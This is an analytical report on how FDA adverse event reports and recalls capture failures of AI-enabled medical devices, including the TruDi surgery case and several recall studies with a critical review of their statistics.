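Codes can describe only the failures that someone reports. In the United States those reports go to the FDA, which has published them in its MAUDE database since 1999. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year, but people who have searched for reports on AI devices have found only about a thousand over several years. These reports are good evidence of the kinds of things that go wrong, but poor evidence of how often AI devices fail or which ones are the most dangerous.

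### Who has to report, and how fast

US reporting rules differ for manufacturers, importers and health care facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes. The table is based on FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and each deadline is counted from the day the organization learns of the event.

| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
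| Maker | Event that needs action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and maker | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Maker | 30 calendar days |
| Health care facility | Death | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
| Health care facility | Serious injury | Maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |

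A hospital may report a malfunction to the FDA but doesn't have to. Doctors' offices have no duty to report at all, and patients can report if they wish. Suppose a stroke triage tool fails to flag a blocked artery, but a radiologist spots it ten minutes later, in time to treat the patient. If someone at the hospital complains to the maker, the maker must assess the complaint and report the failure to the FDA if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. If nobody complains to the maker or reports the failure voluntarily, there is no record of the near miss outside the hospital.

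Manufacturers file more than 95 percent of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS. The database therefore consists mostly of what customers told companies and the companies judged reportable. A company that files a report does not necessarily admit that its product caused the event, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

### Late, summarized and duplicate reports

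Manufacturers file many reports late. Researchers who examined about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022 found that manufacturers had filed 71 percent on time, according to MedTech Dive. They filed another 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event and 9.1 percent later than that, while the remaining 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a total of over 1.2 million late reports. That total must include reports with missing or invalid dates, because the 13.6 percent known to be late amount to only about 600,000. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports.

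One report can also cover many events. Starting in 1997, the FDA let some makers send quarterly spreadsheets about well-known problems instead of individual reports, which kept more than six million records out of MAUDE. The agency ended that program in 2019, but *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a new BMJ study that found the FDA had continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public. In 57 percent of these reports, the maker entered a code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem. In 11 percent, the maker wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from anyone who counted reports. The study covered devices in general, so it doesn't show whether reports on AI devices have the same faults.

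Duplicate reports inflate the count. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and the patient all report the same failure, the FDA's data will contain four records of it.

### A replacement for MAUDE

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for reports on everything it regulates. AEMS began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned for it to replace MAUDE in May. That seems to have taken longer, since the Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published August 18, still describes MAUDE as a database that is updated monthly.

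The new system, AEMS, should make searching easier. Boldrick and Fitzgerald explain in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (2026) that MAUDE's search page covers only ten years and returns at most 500 records at a time. AEMS gives access to device events back to 1986 and can draw charts automatically, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The duty to report stays the same, though the FDA is dropping some country and event codes from the electronic form.

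Morgan Lewis warns that outsiders may misinterpret the data now that it is so easy to plot. The firm advises companies that have an interest in avoiding questions about the data, but its warning is reasonable. AEMS charts show a rising line when a device's reports increase, whether the device is getting worse or just selling well.

### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues made what they call the first systematic assessment of how the FDA tracks AI devices after they go on sale. They matched AI devices that the agency authorized between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them low or moderate risk, to reports in its MAUDE database. This gave them 823 devices and 943 reports. Two products account for 594 of the reports, which leaves 349 for all the others, so most of the devices can't have had any.

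Makers filed 857 of the reports (91 percent) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Malfunctions made up 77 percent of reports on devices without AI. The reports fall under 20 FDA product codes, each covering a type of device. The table shows the five codes with the most reports, plus MRI scanners.

| Type of device | Code | Reports | Malfunctions | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbe identification (bioMérieux) | PEX | 319 | 316 | 3 |
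| Blood glucose meter (DarioHealth) | NBW | 275 | 231 | 42 |
| Heart blood flow analysis (HeartFlow) | PJA | 101 | 94 | 7 |
| Blood cell counters | GKZ | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| Radiotherapy planning | MUJ | 48 | 43 | 5 |
| MRI scanners | LNH | 19 | 3 | 16 |

The ranking depends on whether one counts reports or injuries. The microbe system has the most reports but only three injuries, while MRI scanners have few reports but the second-highest number of injuries. A scanner can hurt people in several ways, and an injury may have nothing to do with the software that processes its images, so the injury count doesn't show that MRI is the second most harmful use of AI.

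Babic and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how concentrated the reports are. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of AI reports, compared with about 85 percent for other devices. But in their table, the four largest codes, each covering a type of device, have 776 of the 943 reports, or 82 percent. Four devices can't have more reports than the four largest types combined, and it takes 12 of the 20 codes to pass 98 percent. The higher figure may be a mistake or come from a different calculation. Without an explanation, 82 percent is the safer figure, and it gives no reason to think that reports on AI devices are more concentrated than reports on other devices.

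A large number of reports may not reflect badly on a product. Babic and colleagues suggest that bioMérieux and DarioHealth may simply be more diligent about reporting than other companies. Many of the glucose meter reports describe user error, such as a customer who used expired test strips. A hospital platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered serious harm, though another such failure could be fatal.

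### Two deaths and a missed diagnosis

Both reports filed as deaths concern the DarioHealth glucose meter. In November 2018 a woman called the company to report that her husband, who used the meter, had died. His death turned out to be unrelated to the device. In February 2019 a husband reported his wife's death but explained that she had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the meter had played a part. The FDA wants makers to use the death category only if the device caused or may have caused the death, so neither case seems to belong there. Anyone sorting the database by event type would find two deaths linked to an AI device and would have to read the narratives to learn that the reporters didn't blame it.

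The injury category has similar problems. In January 2019 a HeartFlow analysis of a patient's heart gave a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found the result had been a false negative and sent the patient for urgent cardiac catheterization. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst working with the software had made a mistake. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the software wasn't at fault.

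That criticism seems too strict. US rules treat user error as a possible factor in a reportable event, and the patient did receive a wrong result from a service that combines software and people. HeartFlow was probably right to file the report as an injury. But the form has no field for whether the machine-learned component, another part of the product or a person caused the error. Babic and colleagues want someone independent to investigate deaths and serious injuries before makers file the reports. This would improve the labels but could delay reports, many of which already arrive late.

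### Missing facts

The event location is missing from all 943 reports. The field is blank in 369 and contains "no information" in 574. The location is also missing from 90 percent of reports on other devices. The form's design may explain this, because event location is among the fields for facilities and distributors, but manufacturers file most of the reports.

Other information is missing more often from AI reports than from device reports overall. The event date is missing from 32 percent of AI reports, compared with 22 percent overall, and the reporter's occupation from 30 percent, compared with 13 percent. Babic and colleagues also write that 73 percent of AI reports don't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent overall. Their counts for this field, 610 of 943, give only 65 percent, which is still well above the overall figure.

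These facts matter especially for AI because its performance can vary between hospitals, and an analyst who doesn't know the setting can't notice the pattern. Companies try to get the missing information but sometimes fail. One DarioHealth customer refused to troubleshoot with the company's staff, and another never answered its messages.

In 2025, Babic and colleagues considered it infeasible to analyze the reports' narratives on a large scale. Language models can now do this, but they can't recover locations or dates that are missing from the reports.

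### Why drift and bias rarely become reports

The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure of the device to perform as intended. Many problems that worry AI researchers don't look like malfunctions in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates an 80 percent chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The software hasn't necessarily failed, because its estimate left a 20 percent chance that the patient was healthy.

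Someone has to look at many patients to find out whether the software works. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. If the predictions were right, about 80 would have it, so the software is badly calibrated. But none of the 70 healthy patients could have discovered this from their own result, and a reporting form covers one event at a time.

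Drift creates the same difficulty. Suppose a tool that looks for pneumonia in a hospital with 50 cases a month misses 8 percent of them in its first year and 16 percent in its third, because the patients have changed. Missed cases would rise from four a month to eight. Each would look just like the misses the maker expected, and MAUDE wouldn't show how many cases the tool got right.

Error counts alone can't show whether a device is biased against a group of patients. MAUDE has fields for a patient's age, sex and race, so in principle an analyst could count the errors for each group. But if 40 of 100 reports concerned Black patients, the analyst would still need to know what share of all the device's patients were Black. The device could be failing Black patients more often than others, or it could be used mainly at hospitals where most patients are Black.

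Babic and colleagues add a third property, **algorithmic stability**, which means that similar patients should get similar results. In mathematical terms, it requires that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

where $f$ is the software's output, $d(x, x')$ measures how different two patients are, and $L$ is a constant that limits how quickly the output can change. They imagine a skin cancer tool that has learned to look for strong contrast between a mole and the skin around it. It would raise more false alarms for pale patients, even when their moles were no more dangerous than anyone else's. A single false alarm wouldn't reveal the cause. At a minimum, someone would have to compare two patients who were alike in every way that matters medically but got different answers.

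People can also misread a correct output. Babic and colleagues describe a diabetes tool that gives its result as log odds, a scale that statisticians find convenient for modeling. Log odds of 2 correspond to a probability of about 88 percent, but a hurried clinician might not know that. The resulting wrong diagnoses would involve no malfunction and would probably go unreported.

### Proposed remedies

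Babic and colleagues propose adding regular updates to the individual reports. Every three months, a maker would tell the FDA about any significant change to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device, such as a move from general wards to intensive care. It would also report performance, with separate results for different groups of patients. To test stability, it would compare pairs of similar patients and search for small changes in the input that reverse the device's answer. The FDA would recommend benchmarks in draft guidance and ask industry to comment on them.

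These updates would reveal many problems that individual reports miss, but mainly those the maker already knows about. If a hospital opens a geriatric ward, the company that supplies its software may never hear of it. Babic and colleagues accept that some changes will go unnoticed and want to encourage more monitoring. To measure accuracy, a maker would also need to know patients' outcomes, which hospitals record. Requiring updates only from makers would probably yield little information unless hospitals agreed to share results.

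The FDA would also need staff to read the updates. Current and former agency scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in a unit that assessed medical AI left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The unit's work included checking whether a model's performance deteriorated over time.

Another proposal is to give each device a label, modeled on food nutrition labels, that lists the people on whom the maker trained and tested the software. If the label showed that the maker had tested a diagnostic tool only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic in California would have reason to be careful about using it for young Black women. A label can't detect drift, but it warns users before they create the conditions for it. It could also explain how to read the output, which might prevent some errors by technicians and analysts. US rules for certified health records software already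 require something similar for predictive tools.

### Device faults and use problems

*More than algorithms*, an earlier study by Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), tried to separate device faults from mistakes in use. It analyzed 266 FDA reports from 2015 to 2021 on devices that use machine learning. Device faults were more common, but use problems were more likely to harm someone. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a later review of evidence on AI safety in health care, about 16 percent of the reports described actual harm, 9 percent an effect on the delivery of care, and 4 percent a near miss.

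The finding about use problems is plausible. A technician can often see that a scan is blurred and repeat it before anyone relies on it, but if a doctor trusts a correct-looking result for a patient the software wasn't designed for, there may be no later step that would catch the error.

Part of the difference could come from reporting, however. A device fault can be reportable as a malfunction even if it hurts nobody, but few people would think to tell the maker about a harmless use problem, because the device appears to have worked. The use problems in the database would then be mostly the harmful ones, even if most use problems in hospitals were harmless. The study's reports also end before ChatGPT appeared and before most of the AI devices now on sale in the US had reached the market.

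### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The case that has attracted the most attention involves the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Reuters reported on it in a February 2026 investigation, available in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on sale.

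Before the change, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

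Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the TruDi system. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in ...". It said it sees no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

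Integra is right that the reports don't prove a cause, but they contain more than its description suggests. A report that a surgeon saw an instrument in the wrong place includes a specific allegation about the device, not just a record that the device was in the room.

The reports don't show whether AI caused the alleged errors. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The new software might have interfered with the tracking, or the surgeons might have relied more on a system that seemed more advanced. The errors might also have had nothing to do with the AI. An investigator would need the software version and the logs from each operation to find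 out.

### What the TruDi counts could mean

Reports about the device rose from eight to at least 100, but Reuters does not say how many operations surgeons performed with it, so the increase alone cannot show whether the device became more dangerous. The table uses the real report counts, with "at least 100" taken as exactly 100, and invented numbers of operations.

| Scenario | Operations before AI | Operations after AI | Reports per 1,000 before | Reports per 1,000 after |
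|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising rate | 4,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Flat rate | 4,000 | 50,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Falling rate | 4,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 1 |

The rate stays flat if the number of operations grew by a factor of 12.5 (100 divided by 8). Because the period after the change lasted about four years and the one before it about three, the number of operations per year would have had to grow about ninefold. That is a lot, but not absurd for a product that had only just gone on sale at the start of the first period.

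The share of problems that people report can change too. The number of reports is roughly

$$\text{reports} = N \times r \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of operations, $r$ the share in which something reportable goes wrong, and $q$ the share of those problems that reach the FDA. If surgeons used TruDi four times as often and $q$ tripled, eight reports would become 96 without any change in $r$. There are reasons to suspect that $q$ rose. Lawsuits make surgeons and companies more alert to problems, and a new owner may handle complaints differently. The FDA lists changes in a firm's reporting process and media coverage among the things that can move the numbers when the true rate hasn't changed. It states that device reports "cannot be used to determine rates of adverse events".

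The severity of the reports does not show whether the device failed more often or whether only its use or reporting grew. One of the eight early reports described an injury, as did about one in ten of the later ones, if each injured person corresponds to one report. The proportion seems to have stayed about the same, as it would if only use or reporting had grown, but it would also stay the same if every kind of failure had become more frequent. A single early injury is also far too little evidence for a reliable comparison.

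The twelvefold increase in reports after a software change, with strokes among the alleged outcomes, is still a good reason to investigate, even if higher sales turn out to explain it. Integra could settle much of the question by publishing the number of operations each year with and without the AI functions. As the system's seller, it is presumably best placed to estimate these numbers.

### Reuters' wider tally

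Reuters also searched for reports on every product on the FDA's list of AI devices, which had 1,357 entries at the time. It found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, or about 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The smaller number is closer to a count of AI failures, but it could be too high or too low. It would include a crash in ordinary code even if the machine-learned part worked correctly, and it might omit a missed tumor if the reporter wrote only that the result was wrong. The larger number includes any reported event involving a listed device, and the FDA's list is incomplete.

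Manufacturers' replies make some of the reports less alarming, but not all. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to filter out false alarms, had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but would not explain every case in full. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyzes prenatal ultrasound images, labeled fetal structures wrongly and matched them with the wrong body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report does not indicate any safety issue. The report didn't mention any harm to a patient, but Samsung Medison's reply is hard to accept without more explanation, since the product is meant to identify fetal structures.

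The FDA added more than 12 million device records to its files in the same period, so the 1,401 reports on AI devices are about one in 9,000. Products that people use in huge numbers dominate the total, so this small share doesn't show that AI devices are safe. In FDA data on reports from late April to late August 2026, the most common device problem was the failure of an implant to fuse with bone, with 172,790 reports. "Computer software problem" had 11,850 across all kinds of devices. A regulator that set its priorities by report counts would focus on implants and might never get to AI.

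The three tallies of AI reports, 266 for 2015 to 2021, 943 for 2010 to 2023 and 1,401 for 2021 to 2025, can't be compared to find a trend because each team used its own list of devices and its own way of matching them to reports. The matching is laborious because device names and codes don't show which devices use AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, an account of searching several regulators' databases, describes screening reports by hand after automated text analysis proved too inaccurate.

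Newer studies combine the reports with other records. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis of radiology AI in which 44.9 percent of the devices had received software updates, and which found links between adverse events, recalls and software defects. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts reports up to August 2024 by type of device problem as part of a study of recalls. But according to *From model failure to system harm*, no estimate of harm from medical AI is yet based on a proper denominator.

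### How failures go unreported

An error becomes a report only if someone notices it, connects it to the device and tells the maker, and the maker judges it reportable. Kale and colleagues list the usual obstacles to reporting problems with medical devices: staff don't realize that a device was involved, don't know how to report, or work in places where reporting is uncommon. They expected especially few reports of indirect harm from AI, such as a patient being treated late because software put their scan at the bottom of the queue.

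Two devices that make the same number of errors can have very different numbers of reports. In a hypothetical example, a triage tool misses 1,000 cases. Doctors later find 300 of them but connect only 60 to the software, because a human also read each scan. They tell the maker about 12, and the maker reports six. Now suppose a glucose meter gives 1,000 absurd readings. Users notice 900 of them immediately, 100 users call the company, and the company reports 60, ten times as many as for the triage tool.

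A glucose meter and a microbe identification system may top the list that Babic and colleagues compiled partly because their errors are easier to catch. A user can check a suspicious glucose reading with a second test, and a laboratory can run another analysis. A patient whose scan was wrongly marked as normal by software has no such check and may not learn of the error for months, if ever.

Some failures never produce an event to report. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage product that works so poorly that the doctors in an emergency department learn to ignore it. The doctors have no injury to report and may see no malfunction, so the maker receives no complaint and the FDA never finds out that the product doesn't work.

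## Which AI devices are recalled, and for what

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than an adverse event report, because the maker has accepted that something is wrong and acted on it. A report shows only that somebody suspected the device. By late 2024, makers had recalled about one in 20 of the AI devices on the FDA's list. The recorded reasons are mostly ordinary software or hardware faults, such as flipped images and broken locks. Few clearly concern how well a machine-learning model performs.

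### The three recall classes

According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, a recalled product can stay in use if the maker corrects it where it is, for instance by repairing it, adjusting its settings or changing its label. The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes according to the harm the fault is likely to cause. The examples and shares below come from *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), in which the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 3,934 recalls of all kinds of devices from fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

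| Class | Likely harm | Example | Share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable chance of serious health problems or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart | 9% |
| II | A temporary or reversible problem, or a slight chance of a serious one | Joint replacement parts in defective bags, which could make them wear out faster | 88% |
| III | Probably none | A breathing circuit with the wrong expiration date on the package | 3% |

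The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order from the device classes it uses before sale. Class III is the highest risk for a device but the lowest for a recall. For example, a Class II stroke triage tool could have a Class I recall if a fault made it miss blocked arteries.

FDA staff choose a recall class by considering whether the fault has already injured anyone and how serious the danger is for the people at risk. Because the fault is known, they can also consider how likely it is to cause harm, which the class assigned to a device before sale does not account for. But the ranking is coarse, and a hospital with ten open recalls would typically find about nine of them in Class II.

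Researchers who study AI recalls have made little use of the classes. The studies below count Class I and Class III recalls equally, so they measure how often makers recall AI devices, not how dangerous the faults were.

### Recall rates among 903 devices

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which Yijun Ren and colleagues published in June 2026, examines which AI devices are most likely to be recalled. It covers 903 devices that the FDA authorized up to August 31, 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 percent, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorization.

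The researchers looked for earlier reports of problems in MAUDE and in field safety notices from the regulators of 18 European countries, including the UK and Switzerland. EU law requires makers to issue these notices, which can concern anything from a labeling error to a faulty algorithm. Europe has no public list of AI devices, so the team searched the notices for the names of devices and makers on the US list. They found 909 matches, of which 179 remained after they removed duplicates and notices about accessories. They then recorded which kinds of problem had been reported for each device, using the broadest IMDRF device-problem categories.

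| Group | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software sold with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |
| No report or notice found | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |
| Report, notice or both found | 77 | 21 | 27.3% |

If clinical studies made no difference, a gap in recalls as large as the one between the 505 devices with a reported study and the other 398 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But the groups may differ in other ways. Devices without studies could, for one, have more recalls because more of them include hardware. A company that adds AI to an existing scanner may need only laboratory tests to show that the new version is equivalent, and scanners have moving parts that can break.

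The table also shows that the researchers found no adverse event report or field safety notice in the databases for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so the databases provided little warning.

### How the time-to-recall model works

Ren and colleagues modeled the time from FDA authorization to recall because a simple percentage would not distinguish a device authorized last month from one that has been on sale for ten years. If a maker had not recalled a device by the end of August 2024, the model counts it only as "not recalled so far".

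The model estimates how likely a maker is, at each moment, to recall a device that it has not recalled yet. Statisticians call this rate the hazard, which is unrelated to a hazard in the sense of a possible source of harm. In the model, it has the form

$$h(t) = h_0(t) \times e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the rate for a reference device of age $t$, and each $x$ is 1 if a device has a certain trait, such as hardware, and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity $e^{\beta}$ is the **hazard ratio** for that trait. A ratio of 2 means that the trait goes with twice the rate of recall at every age, when the other traits are the same.

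The researchers tested more than 30 traits with data on only 43 recalls, so an ordinary model could easily produce patterns that were only noise. They used a Bayesian model that assumes from the start that most traits hardly matter. It pulls weak ratios toward 1, which means no difference, and changes strong ones little. Each result has a 95 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true ratio with 95 percent probability if the model is right.

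Software sold with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Devices with reported use problems had a ratio of 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71). Missing information about clinical studies had a ratio of only 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52), and the researchers did not single out the explicit absence of a study as a factor.

They also converted the ratios into chances of recall within a year for a typical radiology product that combines software and hardware. If nobody has reported a problem with the product, the estimated chance is 3.7 percent with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one. If it has no clinical study and a European notice describes a use problem, the estimate rises to 49 percent, but the interval runs from 10 to 98 percent, which is too wide to be very informative.

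### Which of the findings hold up

Ren and colleagues single out 11 factors, but only two have intervals that exclude 1. These are having hardware and appearing in European notices but not in MAUDE, for which the interval starts at 1.01. The other nine passed because the researchers set a lenient threshold, accepting any factor whose ratio had at least an 80 percent probability of being above 1 or at least the same probability of being below 1. In a model that didn't pull weak ratios toward 1, about 40 percent of irrelevant traits, or 12 out of 30, would pass this test by chance. The researchers' model does pull them toward 1, which lowers that number, though it is hard to tell by how much.

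Timing is a more serious issue for the finding about use problems. The data show whether anyone ever reported a problem with a device, but not whether the report came before the recall. A recall letter can prompt hospitals to report trouble they had ignored. A field safety notice may also be the European announcement of the same corrective action that counts as a recall in the US. If so, devices with notices would naturally also have recalls.

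The number of reports about a device may be more closely linked to recalls than the content of those reports. Makers had recalled 4 of the 9 devices with a report coded "no apparent adverse event" and 5 of the 16 with a report of no identifiable problem. Both codes mean that nobody found anything wrong, yet these rates are much higher than the 4.8 percent for all devices. This is probably because widely used devices attract more reports of every kind and give their makers more chances to discover a fault. Wide use could also explain much of the high recall rate among devices with use problems (12 of 31).

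The abstract overstates the evidence when it says that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls". Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined the causes recorded for 162 recalls of AI devices and found use error in only two. Both results could be right, because a confusing screen can lead to reports of misuse and then to a recall that the maker attributes to software design. But neither study shows that use problems trigger more recalls than other faults do.

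The link between hardware and recalls is solid and easy to explain, since a product with both hardware and software can fail in more ways. There is also a real difference in recalls between devices with and without a clinical study, but it is uncertain how much of that difference is due to the study itself.

### Why another team counted 182 recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, reported much larger numbers, linking 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. The numbers differ mainly because Ren and colleagues asked whether and when a maker had recalled each device, whereas Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a device with an FDA recall number. If one software fault affected three listed scanners and the FDA issued two recall numbers for each, Lee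 and colleagues would count six recalls, but Ren and colleagues would count three recalled devices.

That doesn't explain why Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices. They started with 47 more devices and searched for recalls until November 2024, about three months longer than Ren and colleagues. These differences seem too small to account for all 17, so the teams probably also matched devices to recalls differently. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the letter's numbers.

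Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 40 (5.8 percent) of the 691 devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023. The share of recalled devices is between about 5 and 6 percent in all three studies, but the number of recalls varies far more.

The letter's best-known finding is that 43 percent of the recalls took place within a year of authorization, about double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The risk of recall is highest in that first year. The letter also estimates how many devices would reach a given age without any recall. By that estimate, makers recall 3.4 percent of devices in the first year, then about 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and 0.9 percent a year over the two after that. This estimate avoids two problems that could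 distort the 43 percent figure, which are that a few devices with many early recalls could dominate it and that many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period in which the FDA cleared the device, but not for hardware, so their figure may be too high. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, but also for reported problems. A clinical study might have prevented some of those problems, so their figure may be too low.

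### What was wrong with the recalled devices

Lee and colleagues put 109 of the 182 recalls in the category of diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 in that of delayed or lost functions. "Diagnostic error" might suggest that a model misread a scan, but the details that Lin and colleagues collected suggest that this is seldom what happened. They attribute 85 of 113 recalls to software. The examples include:

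- images that could appear flipped or reversed
- scans from a different patient that opened during a comparison
- a program that underestimated the radiation dose in part of the body
- a blood glucose reading that the software logged twice

Other recalls had nothing to do with software. One maker recalled a scanner because lubricating grease could leave dots or lines on images of the head. Another issued a recall because the handle of a probe might crack. These count as recalls of AI devices because some part of each product uses AI. Lin and colleagues give an example for each of the 40 recalled devices. Only one example clearly concerns how well the software detects disease. In that case, low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment. None of the examples describes performance that declined over time or differed between groups of patients.

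Five devices account for more than half of the 113 recalls, and one of them had 27.

Chen and colleagues found that software design was the cause listed in FDA records for 42 percent of AI device recalls, compared with 32 percent of recalls of software-related devices and 7 percent of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. AI devices resemble other medical software in this respect. The software design category doesn't distinguish badly trained models from mistakes in ordinary code, and in another 23 percent of AI device recalls the company was still investigating the cause.

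### The evidence behind the authorizations

Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the letter, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. The same is true of devices that have not been recalled. Ren and colleagues took their data on studies and recalls from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, only 12 had a randomized trial, and makers have recalled one of those 12. For about half of the 505, the public documents don't give the study's design. Fewer than a third of the 505 have separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter have them for different age groups.

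Most of these studies also measure accuracy rather than benefit to patients. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues searched for trials of 1,357 authorized AI devices and found only three devices tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission. The search relied mainly on trial registration numbers in FDA summaries, so it could have missed some trials. But Lin and colleagues looked for reported results in the summaries of 691 devices and also found patient outcomes for only three.

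Without such trials, some hazards could stay hidden indefinitely. Suppose a highly accurate tool for sorting stroke patients raises their death rate from 10 to 11 percent, perhaps because doctors wait for its alert before they look at a scan. A hospital that treats 300 such patients a year would have about 33 deaths instead of 30, which is well within normal variation. Nobody could tell which three patients would have survived, so there would be no adverse event to report and no fault to prompt a recall.

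A randomized trial would need roughly 30,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after authorization. A trial of that size would detect large harms but would have only about an 11 percent chance of detecting this difference.

Checks against patient records can reveal other failures that staff overlook. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis warning model that more than half of US hospitals had installed. In a test by outside researchers, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

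### A sign of danger or of a careful maker

A device is recalled only if someone finds a fault and acts on it. GAO found that manufacturers had identified the problem in 96 percent of device recalls. The FDA identified nearly all the rest, and it has not ordered a recall since 1992. A company that never checks its products could therefore have fewer recalls than one that checks them regularly.

According to ECRI's *CDRH Report* (2014), the annual number of device recalls rose by 97 percent between fiscal years 2003 and 2012, and the FDA itself attributed the rise to its own safety work and greater awareness among companies. The agency was partly judging its own work, but part of its explanation is specific and plausible. Mondaq reports that many recalls came from companies that had become more cautious after the FDA cited them for breaking recall rules.

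A device that has never been recalled may still be unsafe. ProPublica reports that Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines, without notifying the FDA, before it started a recall. GAO describes another case, in which an FDA inspector discovered in 2023 that a maker had failed to report skin burns from its warming blankets. The recall did not begin until December 2024.

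The two explanations are hard to separate for AI. Public companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also tend to sell more scanners, have more customers who might notice a fault, and employ more people to investigate complaints. Makers of software-only products can sometimes correct a fault in a routine update. Lee and colleagues did not count these updates unless the makers labeled them as recalls, so the low recall rate for software may partly reflect how companies describe their repairs.

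Open recalls are also weak evidence of neglect. Lee and colleagues found that 59 percent of the AI recalls were unresolved, but GAO found a similar share, 62 percent, among recalls of all devices. Some of the delay comes from the FDA, which takes an average of 263 business days to close a Class I recall after the maker reports finishing it. FDA officials told GAO that they lack the staff to close recalls sooner.

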